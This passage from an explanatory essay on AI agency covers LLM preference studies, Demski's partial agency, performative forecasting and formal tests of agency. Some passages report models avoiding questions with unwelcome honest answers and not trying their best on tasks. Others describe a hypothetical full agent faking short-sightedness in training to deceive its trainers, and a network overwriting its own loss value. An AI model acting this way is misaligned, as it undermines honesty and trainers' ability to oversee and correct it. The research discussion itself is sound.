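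The predictions became steadily more accurate as models got larger. For the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen trios of outcomes produced circular preferences. Choosing by coin toss would give 25 percent, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the expected utility of their outcomes.

However, a forced choice can hide incomplete preferences, because the model can't choose to keep what it has. When the researchers offered GPT-4o either $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They concluded that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A", and found that averaging over both orders made the utility function fit much better.

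That is a reasonable explanation, but a gap in the model's preferences could produce the same answers. Thornley's example of the egg and the album suggests a way to distinguish them, since a small bonus breaks a tie but doesn't close a gap. The three amounts of money are too far apart to show whether the model has a tie or a gap. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at 3,100 dollars, that would point to a gap. An averaged score of 50 percent is consistent with both.

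Wording seems to matter less than order. *Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o and a smaller version of it each gave very similar rankings of outcomes when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them or placed them after long software logs. This suggests that trivial changes don't usually alter a model's preferences much, although similar rankings can still hide reversals between options that the model ranks almost equally.

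Nothing in how a language model works guarantees such consistency, as Buchanan and Foster stress, so researchers have to test for it. One of their tests presents the same alternative under two labels, and the model should give both labels the same probability. Models also have to express other people's preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a model's choices on behalf of a person fit a single scale of value in dollars, and reports that they do not.

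### Choosing work and then doing it

Saying which of two events is better has no consequences for the model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made the choice slightly more consequential by having 20 models choose a task and then start work on it. In one experiment, a model could do a certain number of items or twice as many. Models chose the smaller number more often for tedious tasks, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, even when both kinds of task required the same amount of output. This difference was larger in more capable models.

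Wang and colleagues also let the models choose which of two questions to answer. Every model tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Nearly all favoured questions that the researchers had built from essays the models wrote when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for "leisure", and doubt that developers trained it deliberately. But a model that already tends to produce a certain kind of text may also favour questions that lead to it, without pursuing any further goal.

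More capable models again had fewer circular preferences. For the questions, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its rate of circular choices was −0.67, or −0.60 when Wang and colleagues left out six models that strongly favoured options in one position. For choices between professional tasks, a similar exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. *Utility Engineering* treats a position bias as harmless indifference and averages it out, whereas Wang and colleagues count it as incoherence whatever the cause. Their stricter standard is better for predicting what a system will do, because a real assistant is given its options in one order and acts once.

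The models behaved differently in their free time. When they could only write, 84 percent of their essays were contemplative, often about memory and attention. When the researchers gave them web access and a computer to run commands on, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. A study of written answers alone would not have predicted this, so the tools available to a model partly determine its apparent tastes.

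These experiments also help to show that the stable preferences are best understood as those of one candidate, the default assistant, which is a character that the same weights reliably produce in one conversation after another. The preferences can't belong to a single conversation of the kind Chalmers describes, because *Utility Engineering* sampled the answers independently and found an order that runs across many separate exchanges. They don't belong to the weights regardless of character either, because the utilities depended on which character the model was told to play. When the researchers told a model to answer as various American politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13.

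### Why a good fit is not a motive

The politicians also show why a well-fitting utility function doesn't prove that a model acts on it. A model that answers as Sanders can rank policies in an orderly way, but that is no reason to think it will promote those policies when it fixes a computer program. A utility function fitted to answers summarises those answers, and researchers have to look at other behaviour to test whether the same ranking guides it.

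*Utility Engineering* asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 percent of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but the answers are still only statements about what a model would do.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed a more direct test. They first asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fit. The models then wrote essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Three other language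 models, without seeing what was at stake, compared pairs of entries, one written for an outcome the model had ranked high and the other for an outcome it had ranked low.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
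| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is not distinguishable from chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval, 48.7 to 53.6 percent, includes 50 percent. The others show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. A sentence asking for effort improved the writing, but the prospect of saving a thousand lives didn't.

The appeal for effort improved the models' work, so they had not been doing their best. This answers the objection that a good assistant should do its best whatever the prize. A utility maximiser would already have tried harder if doing so could raise the chance of a much-preferred outcome. The models may not have treated the sponsor's promise as real, though it is then hard to see why a harmful outcome made their writing worse. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained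 models to avoid, so this effect may come from training against harm and have little to do with a general scale of value.

Other evidence is mixed. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but that those preferences had little or no reliable effect on how well the models performed tasks. In *Value Leakage* (2026), how long models persisted with a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money, which suggests that preferences can affect effort in some settings. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and a short essay gives a system fewer opportunities to pursue an outcome than a long task with tools does.

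Even when preferences affect behaviour, they may change with the situation. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the one-off choices economists use to measure preferences with the same models' choices in strategic games. Every model appeared to give a lot of weight to the environment in the one-off choices and much less in the games, where the models also gave less weight to their partner's payoff. A utility function fitted to the one-off choices would therefore overstate how generously the models play the games.

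### Goals that come from outside

Some of the disagreement comes from treating agency as a single property. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025; working paper, updated July 2026) instead describes a profile of seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees. An agent represents its surroundings, has goals, works out the expected value of different actions and chooses among them. It also plans ahead while monitoring its progress, learns when results differ from its expectations, and does all this without outside control. On this view, a sponge larva is a minor agent because it can swim towards light, avoid immediate threats and find a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room is also a minor agent.

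The profile makes it easier to compare the candidates. The weights alone represent a great deal, but they never start an action or learn from ordinary use. A conversation can contain a plan, but without tools it can carry out the plan only by persuading someone to act. The scaffolded system scores higher on nearly every capacity. Pip, for example, can check the stock, place an order, notice that the flour didn't arrive and write a note to use another miller. The best candidate for the agent is therefore usually this larger system, with the model as its most important component.

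A language model agent's goals come mostly from the people who use it. Chai and Railton observe that the users of today's AI agents usually set the final goal, as a passenger chooses a driverless car's destination, while the system works out the steps. Zhou and Ackerman's results fit this, since an explicit request influenced the models much more than an outcome they had ranked highly. Pip may prefer metaphors to stock-taking and still count the sacks every morning because its instructions require it. The bakery's written instructions are a better guide to what Pip will order than any utility function fitted to the model's survey answers.

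Chai and Railton don't think agency requires this arrangement. Humans and other animals form and revise their final goals as well as their plans, which makes them more flexible when circumstances change. Whether AI systems come to do the same depends partly on what their developers reward in training.

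## Do training and competition produce full agents or partial ones?

A developer who trains a forecasting program wants its forecasts to match the world. If the forecasts can influence events, the program can improve the match by changing either its forecasts or the world, but the developer usually wants it to change only the forecasts. Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, noticed that many systems optimise selectively like this. He calls them partial agents, whereas a full agent would use every means of influence it had.

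Demski wanted to know why partial agents seemed to be everywhere in nature. He had tended to assume that full agents would win in the long run, because a system that ignores a useful channel should lose to a competitor that exploits it. For example, an impatient trader can steadily lose money to a patient one.

### Two ways to maximise one payoff

Suppose an agent's payoff $f(x, y)$ depends on what it does, $x$, and on what others expect it to do, $y$. The others know the agent well, so their expectation is correct and $y$ equals $x$. A full agent allows for the fact that changing its behaviour also changes the expectation. It therefore looks for the $x$ that maximises

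$$f(x, x).$$

A partial agent treats the expectation as fixed while it chooses. It ends up at some $x^*$ for which

$$x^* \in \arg\max_x f(x, x^*),$$

which means that when others expect $x^*$, the agent can do no better than $x^*$. Game theory's standard solution, the Nash equilibrium, assumes that every player reasons in this way.

Full and partial agents can behave very differently. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver with a predictable character gains by being someone who usually goes straight, because the opponent will expect it and swerve. A partial agent misses this advantage because it treats the opponent's expectation as something it can't affect.

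Programmers can create partial optimisation deliberately with a stop-gradient. To train a neural network, a program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score, then adjusts the weights to improve it. A stop-gradient makes the program treat some quantity as a constant in that calculation, even if it depends on the weights. Applying a stop-gradient to $y$ gives the partial agent's rule.

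Demski's colleague Evan Hubinger used the word "myopia" for a related idea, a system that considers only how best to answer the current question. Demski used the word "directionality". When people's beliefs don't match the world, they are supposed to change their beliefs, although changing the world would improve the match just as well. Preferences work in the opposite direction, and people change the world to suit them. An AI system that lets its operators use an off switch, when it could have stopped them, also does not use a channel of influence available to it.

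### A forecast that changes the outcome

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability $q$ that a town's petrol stations will run dry tomorrow. Drivers who hear a high figure rush to fill their tanks, so the true probability of a shortage is $0.2 + 0.6q$. The forecaster's loss is the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome, where a shortage counts as 1 and no shortage as 0. If the true probability is $p$, the expected loss is

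$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term on the right is the penalty for inaccuracy, and the second is the penalty for an unpredictable outcome. A partial agent treats $p$ as given, so it can reduce only the first term, by reporting $q = p$. The drivers' reaction makes $p = 0.2 + 0.6q$, so the two are equal only when $q = 0.5$. This report is a fixed point, a forecast that is still accurate after people have heard it.

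A full optimiser takes the drivers' reaction into account. Substituting $0.2 + 0.6q$ for $p$ gives an expected loss of

$$0.2 + 0.2q - 0.2q^2.$$

| Report | True probability | Cost of inaccuracy | Cost of unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The honest report has a higher expected loss than any other report from 0 to 1. A full optimiser would accept some inaccuracy to make the outcome easier to predict. Calming the drivers and starting a panic would work equally well.

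Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied a family of problems that includes this one. Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting their true belief. The researchers proved that for every such rule there are situations in which the only honest forecast doesn't score best. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, an honest forecast almost never scores best.

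A better rule helps only a little. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues showed that a designer can choose a rule that makes the best-scoring report as close to honest as they like. But the rewards then have to vary so much that a human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can get the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to honest.

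The method that works is to hold the outcome's probability fixed while choosing the forecast, then update that probability and repeat. A forecaster who starts at 0 and always moves to the probability that the last report produced will report 0.2, then 0.32, then 0.392, and eventually settle at 0.5. The expected loss rises throughout, from 0.20 to 0.25, although each step would have reduced it if the drivers had not reacted to the new forecast.

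### Why learning favours the partial kind

Demski's explanation is that most learning rewards partial agency by default. A network in training might be able to give a bad answer to one question that makes the next question much easier. If the bad answer loses one point and the easier question gains five, a full optimiser would give the bad answer. But ordinary training adjusts the network for one question at a time, weakening whichever parts produced the bad answer and strengthening those that answered the easy question correctly.

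These may be different parts. Demski compares the second group to parasites, because they benefit from the manipulation without giving anything up. Parts of the network that don't manipulate do better on the first question and can do just as well on the second, so over time they come to dominate.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system on rewards for its actions, can credit an early action with a later reward. Demski thinks this ability is limited, because learning requires a system to do roughly the same thing many times and get feedback each time. Training is therefore divided into episodes, and the system gets no credit for benefits that come after an episode ends. Where there are no fixed episodes, trainers usually give distant rewards less weight, which has a similar effect. Demski knew of no training method that rewarded full agency, but he did not claim that none exists.

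According to one reader of *Partial Agency*, training a full agent would require a program outside the universe that simulates all of history, scores the agent at the end, improves it and starts again. A real learner has to learn inside the world from fragments of its history, so it will always miss some effects of its actions. This supports Demski's view that full agency is an ideal that real systems can only approach.

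Competition can have the same result. A gene can spread by reducing rivals' reproduction as well as by helping its own carriers, even if the whole species shrinks. Treutlein and Hudson (2023), in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, find a more benign version in a model of prediction markets. The market's forecast is a weighted average of the traders' forecasts, and each trader gets a separate score. If every trader has little weight, the market ends up close to an honest fixed point, because no trader can do much to change the outcome.

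With the petrol figures, even two traders of equal weight would settle on 0.5. Both would score better if they agreed to report 0. A contract to do so would move the market closer to being a single agent, and would also make it start steering events.

### When selection rewards steering

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested how easily short-sighted training can produce far-sighted behaviour. In one experiment, a simple learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. In each round, defecting rather than cooperating gained it half a point immediately but lost it a full point in the next round, so always cooperating was better in the long run. Learners trained only on the current round's reward almost always defected, as intended.

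The researchers then added population-based training, a common method in which many learners train in parallel and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. They kept the same scoring and the same short-sighted inner training method. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. A learner that had cooperated in the previous round now had a higher reward, so it was more likely to be copied.

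Krueger and colleagues largely prevented this by moving the learners between copies of the game after every round. The benefit of cooperating then went to the next learner to arrive, and cooperation fell to nearly its original level. The result fits Demski's argument about parasites, which is that far-sighted behaviour spreads when its benefits return to whatever produced it and dies out when others can take them.

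The remedy didn't work well in a more realistic simulation of a news service, where showing readers an article increased their interest in similar ones. Recommenders trained in populations predicted clicks more accurately, but also changed their readers' interests further and faster. Training can fail to produce short-sighted behaviour even without a population. When the researchers set Q-learning (a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action) to ignore future rewards, three of five runs still kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

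Treutlein and Hudson reach a similar conclusion mathematically. Ordinary gradient training treats each observed outcome as given and tends to lead a forecaster to an honest fixed point. But many reinforcement methods have the forecaster try different reports and learn from how well each one scores overall. In the petrol example, a forecaster trained this way will learn to report 0 or 1, because those reports score best. A developer who compares several training set-ups and keeps the one with the lowest total loss may also accidentally remove a stop-gradient.

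This matters for language models because they are trained both to predict text and through reinforcement. A model gains nothing by steering events when it is learning to predict text that already exists. Through reinforcement, it can learn which actions change a situation to its advantage.

### Systems that only look short-sighted

In reply to Demski, Hubinger pointed out that a full agent can look like a partial one. If it cares less about the distant future, it may do well in short episodes. It may also behave short-sightedly during training to deceive its trainers into leaving its goals alone. Training would then reward it just as it would a real partial agent. Hubinger also suspected that full agents might be simpler to build, because maximising one thing is mathematically more natural than maximising it through some channels and not others.

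Demski accepted that simplicity might make full agents more common in practice, but thought a theory could still study what training favours in the long run. He had already noted that his argument about parasites has an exception when part of a network starts planning towards a goal. That part may produce both the manipulation and its benefits. No other part has the information needed to act as a parasite, so the planner can keep growing stronger. The argument is therefore least reassuring for the systems that are best at planning. This doesn't show that such planners arise, but short-sighted behaviour in training isn't good evidence that a network has none.

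In another reply, the researcher Wei Dai distinguished being myopic from changing beliefs to fit the world, which Demski had treated as one idea. A network trained to answer questions might come to care about the number in the computer's memory that records its loss, and might find a way to overwrite it. Hubinger thought this unlikely, because such a goal requires a detailed understanding of the computer, but Demski accepted the distinction. The steering forecaster, for example, looks no further ahead than tomorrow's score but still changes events to suit its forecast.

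Demski ended his post by saying the concept of partial agency is probably confused. It seems odd to call a system "partial" for not tampering with its own rewards, and an impatient system may just have a preference about time. He still thought the concept referred to something real. The clearest use of his idea is to ask which effects of its behaviour a system optimises, since systems with the same label can optimise very different effects.

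### What customers will pay for

Developers also decide how much agency to build in, and customers influence that decision. A customer who can state an objective and leave the strategy to a machine saves a lot of work, which gives companies a reason to build goal-directed systems. Grace argues that it doesn't give them a reason to build full utility maximisers. If a maximiser with slightly wrong goals would be disastrous, then systems that come closer to maximising utility should also cause unpleasant surprises, though less severe ones, for customers who can't say exactly what they want.

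These customers may prefer a weak pseudo-agent that does most of the job in familiar ways. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unexpected ways. She expects companies to settle on a moderate level of agency, but thinks it will probably be higher than is good for society because some side effects harm people other than the buyer.

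Her argument is strongest when side effects appear quickly and fall on the customer. A business may also accept risks it would otherwise avoid if its competitors use more ambitious systems. Demand therefore gives companies a reason to limit agency, but competition can weaken it.

In 2022 Grace also sketched a world in which the pressure towards agency was weak. Most customers would want systems like GPT, or the picture generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about in the world. Companies could easily avoid making agents if they wanted to, and training would never produce one unexpectedly.

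### Week-long tasks

By 2026 AI companies were working hard on systems that carry out long tasks. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve models at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report. If the reward comes only at the end of a long task, training has to reinforce early steps for their later effects. In Demski's terms, the episode is longer, but effects after it ends still earn no reward.

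METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon. This is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at roughly 16 hours.

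These numbers are very uncertain. The interval around the 12-hour estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures task difficulty and doesn't mean a model can work alone for that long. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security, and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR describes them as much cleaner than most paid work.

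METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Models did much worse when success depended on judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports.

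This is good evidence of pressure towards some kinds of agency. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the earlier growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. A system that recovers from a mistake and finds another way to finish has an ability that Grace's reflex machine lacked. Her sketch of a world where people mostly wanted systems like the GPT of 2022 is out of date, although customers may still limit how much control they hand over. *Faster, Please!* doubts that a record time horizon will by itself persuade American companies to give up control.

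Success on long tasks is much weaker evidence of coherence. A model could do a week's worth of work raising one shop's profits, then do an equally good job for a rival trying to take its customers. It would not need a single scale of value covering both goals to do this. Larger models give fewer circular answers when researchers ask them to choose between outcomes, but METR's tests don't measure this.

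They also leave out most of the situations in which incoherence would lead to losses. A money pump, for example, requires a trading partner, and a model working alone on a program has none. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways in which its original tasks differed from real ones: none involved other autonomous agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalised mistakes.

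Training corrects an inconsistency only if the inconsistency lowers the reward, and even then the correction may replace it with another, as when Grace's imagined fruit lover lowered its opinion of oranges and still had circular preferences. To train such preferences out reliably, a developer would have to include tasks in which somebody exploits them.

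## How can one test how much of an agent something is?

A system can get good results through simple habit or luck, without pursuing a goal, so researchers have proposed formal tests of agency. Three of the best known are attempts to make Dennett's intentional stance exact, and a fourth comes from economics. The tests often give different results for the same system.

### A goal or a rule?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting a system. A device follows a fixed rule that turns what it senses into what it does. An agent has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. The observer starts with even odds between the two. If $G$ is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the candidate goals, and $D$ is its probability averaged over all the candidate rules, then

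$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{G}{G + D}.$$

Some rule will always reproduce the behaviour, but when there are very many possible rules, each starts with a tiny prior probability. Orseau and his colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A rule could depend on the triangle's last move and on what was in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion rules, but there were only four possible goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the goals as under the rules. When it ran in circles, its path was much more probable under the rules. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough.

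On another path, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon, then turned back and went to the green one. A rule explained this path much better than a goal did if the observer assumed that agents never change their goals, but a goal explained it much better if the observer allowed occasional changes. The result of the test therefore depends on which kinds of agent the observer has thought of.

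Orseau and his colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge", because "heat the room when it is below 20 degrees" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. A market for a single good is probably similar, because "the price rises when buyers want more than sellers offer" is about as short as "the market tries to balance supply and demand" and gives much the same predictions. For a supermarket chain, the answer depends on the decision. The rule "charge the same price everywhere" predicts price differences between the chain's own stores better than the goal of making a profit does, but the profit goal better predicts differences between chains.

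A language model looks more like an agent on this test. Orseau and his colleagues discuss a comparable case, the part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that turns a board position directly into a move. Describing it as a rule takes a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but the goal of winning at Go is very simple to state. Similarly, we can predict what a coding assistant will do from a far shorter description if we say "it is trying to fix this bug" than if we list its weights, though the goal changes with each new request.

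The test has a technical weakness if any computer program can count as a rule, because one of those programs will contain a goal and a planner for pursuing it. The goal explanation can then never beat the rules by more than a fixed amount, however much evidence the observer collects. Orseau and his colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, but then the result depends partly on the size of the penalty.

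### Would it act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. It points out that a test based only on actual behaviour might mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be the right size to block a pipe, because that size is ideal for stopping the water. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider. A company, by contrast, would probably change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

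The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, and ice on the floor makes the mouse slip the wrong way one time in four. An experimenter changes these numbers, gives the mouse time to learn, and sees whether its choices change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse should go left. If the ice now reverses most of its moves, it should set off away from the cheese.

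A further experiment can separate the mouse's goal from its means. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse stands, the mouse will stop adjusting to the ice, since it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and his colleagues' procedure repeats such experiments for every part of a system. They prove that it correctly identifies all the decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond in the best possible way.

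A thermostat fails this test because it would still switch the heater on in the cold if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers, considered together, pass. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that a program trained by reinforcement learning generally fails once finished, because its policy is frozen, while the training process passes. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

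A language model's weights are frozen too, but the model can read about a change in text. If someone tells Pip that the miller no longer reads email, Pip can phone the miller or order from someone else. The scaffolded system therefore passes to the extent that it makes such adjustments. A sceptic could still describe them as a single fixed rule responding to different inputs.

### A price cap as an experiment

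Governments sometimes run a version of this test on markets by imposing a price cap. Suppose that when bread costs $p$ dollars a loaf, a town's bakers bring $20p$ loaves to market and residents want to buy $120 - 20p$. Without a cap, the price settles at 3 dollars and the bakers sell 60 loaves. If the government caps the price at 2 dollars, the bakers bring only 40 loaves, although residents want 80.

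A queue forms and grows until people spend about 2 dollars' worth of time waiting, because people would buy exactly 40 loaves if the price and the waiting time together came to 4 dollars. If the bakers can take secret side payments instead, a payment of 1 dollar brings their income per loaf back to 3 dollars, and they bring 60 loaves again. They might also bake worse bread or save bread for their friends. Other restrictions have similar effects. Traders often get round a ban by using intermediaries, and people whose currency has collapsed use foreign money or goods to trade.

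The goals of the market's members are enough to explain how it adapted to a change in what trading can achieve, even though this adaptation looks like the behaviour of an agent. People queue because they want bread, and bakers take side payments because they want money. If the bakers could not keep the side payments, they would stop taking them, even though the town would still be short of bread. The queue also wastes 80 dollars' worth of time, which is a strange choice for an agent whose goal is to distribute bread efficiently. To show that the market had a goal of its own, someone would need to find a response that served this goal and that no member had a reason to make.

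Kenton and his colleagues' procedure can give either answer, depending on which variables the observer includes. They acknowledge that if the model omits a real decision, the procedure will label the variables which that decision directly affects as decisions. An economist who records only prices, sales and the length of the queue could therefore conclude that the market decides how long the queue should be. If the economist adds the choices of buyers and bakers, the procedure attributes the decisions to them instead.

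A company's decisions also become its members' decisions when the observer adds the directors' votes. But a company, unlike a bread market, usually has someone whose job is to notice changes and respond on its behalf. The procedure can also make the opposite mistake and merge several agents into one. In one of Kenton and his colleagues' examples, a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, and the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

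### How much does a goal improve prediction?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a number where Kenton and colleagues give a yes or no. They start with a candidate utility function. For every level of success a system could have, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the system except its goal and its skill. They then choose the skill level that best predicts what the system does. For a single decision between $n$ actions, the score is

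$$\max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(a) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right],$$

where $\pi_\beta(a)$ is the probability that the model with skill $\beta$ gives to the action $a$ that the system takes. Where there are several decisions, their contributions add up.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.50$. A random guess gets $\ln\frac12 = -0.69$. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum, and so would one that always ran away from it, because the cheese's position would predict its choice equally well.

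A thermostat that never makes a mistake gets the maximum score for keeping a room warm, although it fails Kenton and his colleagues' test. A market of traders like Alice and Bob can also get a perfect score as long as their shares of wealth stay fixed, because a single utility function then predicts their joint purchases. The market's score will fall as wealth moves between them. Profit would predict some of a company's decisions well and others badly.

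Scores depend on how hard the goal is as well as how well the system pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best routes across a grid beside a cliff. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 with one target square to 16.8 with three, then rose to 18.9 with four. More routes reach a larger target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was trying to. When a program searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The best routes always led to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted them well.

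The choice of what to measure matters even more. If a utility function can reward the system's own actions, every system that always does the same thing in the same situation can get full marks, because some function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think there is little point in scoring a language model on the text it produces. It would make more sense to score Pip on how much flour the bakery has. A low score could also mean that the researchers measured the wrong thing.

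The score cannot separate ends from means either. If a shop's decisions affect its profit only through its sales and costs, the shop will score at least as high for some goal about sales and costs as for profit. Calculating the score also requires being able to try out different behaviour in the same environment, which is possible for a supermarket chain's prices but not for a whole national economy.

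### Do the choices contradict each other?

Economists have an older test, revealed preference, that needs no candidate goal. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, they show that they like the first at least as much. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases fits some ordinary utility function exactly when these revealed preferences contain no contradictory loops.

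Alice and Bob can fail this test together even though neither would fail it alone. Suppose Bob has all the money on Monday and Alice has all of it on Tuesday. Bob spends two thirds of it on mushrooms, and Alice spends two thirds on peppers.

| | Monday (Bob) | Tuesday (Alice) |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a pepper | $1.00 | $1.25 |
| Price of a mushroom | $1.25 | $1.00 |
| Purchases | 20 peppers, 32 mushrooms | 32 peppers, 20 mushrooms |
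| Total cost | $60 | $60 |
| Cost of the other day's purchases | $57 | $57 |

An observer who saw only the totals would think the pair preferred Monday's basket on Monday and Tuesday's on Tuesday, although on each day the other basket was cheaper. Afriat also suggested measuring how far the budgets would have to shrink for the contradiction to disappear. Here they would have to shrink by 5 percent, so the market is only slightly inconsistent.

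A thermostat passes a test of consistent choice because it always makes the same choice in the same situation, but this is little evidence that it is an agent. Shoppers who choose at random can also pass as a group, since their average purchases look like those of someone with steady tastes. For a company, the test is whether it could have made more money at today's prices by doing what it did last month. A board with circular preferences would fail a similar test if it voted on every pair of projects. Larger language models would mostly pass, since they give few circular answers in surveys.

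An observer who infers preferences from choices can also mistake a gap in those preferences for indifference or a contradiction. The pizza eater who keeps whichever pizza they have will sometimes choose pepperoni over mushroom and sometimes the reverse. These choices look consistent only if the observer also records which pizza they started with.

### Why the tests disagree

Researchers have mostly tried the first three tests on small artificial worlds, so many of the verdicts in this table are inferences from the definitions:

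| System | Does a goal beat a rule? | Would it adapt? | Does a utility function predict it? | Are its choices consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline | Only with its designers | Perfectly, for room temperature | Yes, trivially |
| Market | Borderline | Yes, through its traders | Well, if wealth shares are fixed | Not when wealth moves |
| Company | For some decisions | Usually | Partly, for profit | Depends on its procedures |
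| Language model | Usually, within one task | Weights no, scaffolded system often | Depends on what is measured | Mostly, if it is large |

The thermostat passes the prediction test but fails the adaptation test because only the adaptation test changes the heater. To predict tomorrow's room temperature, one can safely treat the thermostat as wanting 20 degrees, unless one plans to rewire the heater. Two tests can also give different results because they include different things in the system, for example if one covers only the thermostat and the other also covers its designers.

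A test's result can even depend on how the researcher draws the system. Kenton and colleagues' procedure needs a separate variable for each part of the system that can change how it works. MacDermott and colleagues show that the procedure finds an agent when a diagram of a mouse includes these variables, such as one for the mouse's habits, but not when an essentially identical diagram leaves them out. They admit that their own measure can give two nearly identical systems very different scores if one early choice takes the systems to different places. They suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, may help.

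*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, either from a system's behaviour or by looking for goals inside it. An observer does have to choose the variables, the candidate goals and the conditions, but once these are fixed, anyone who repeats the mouse calculation will get 0.19. Calling something an agent without specifying these choices is therefore incomplete, but a claim that a particular goal predicts its behaviour under particular conditions can be objectively right or wrong.

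### What people think is coherent

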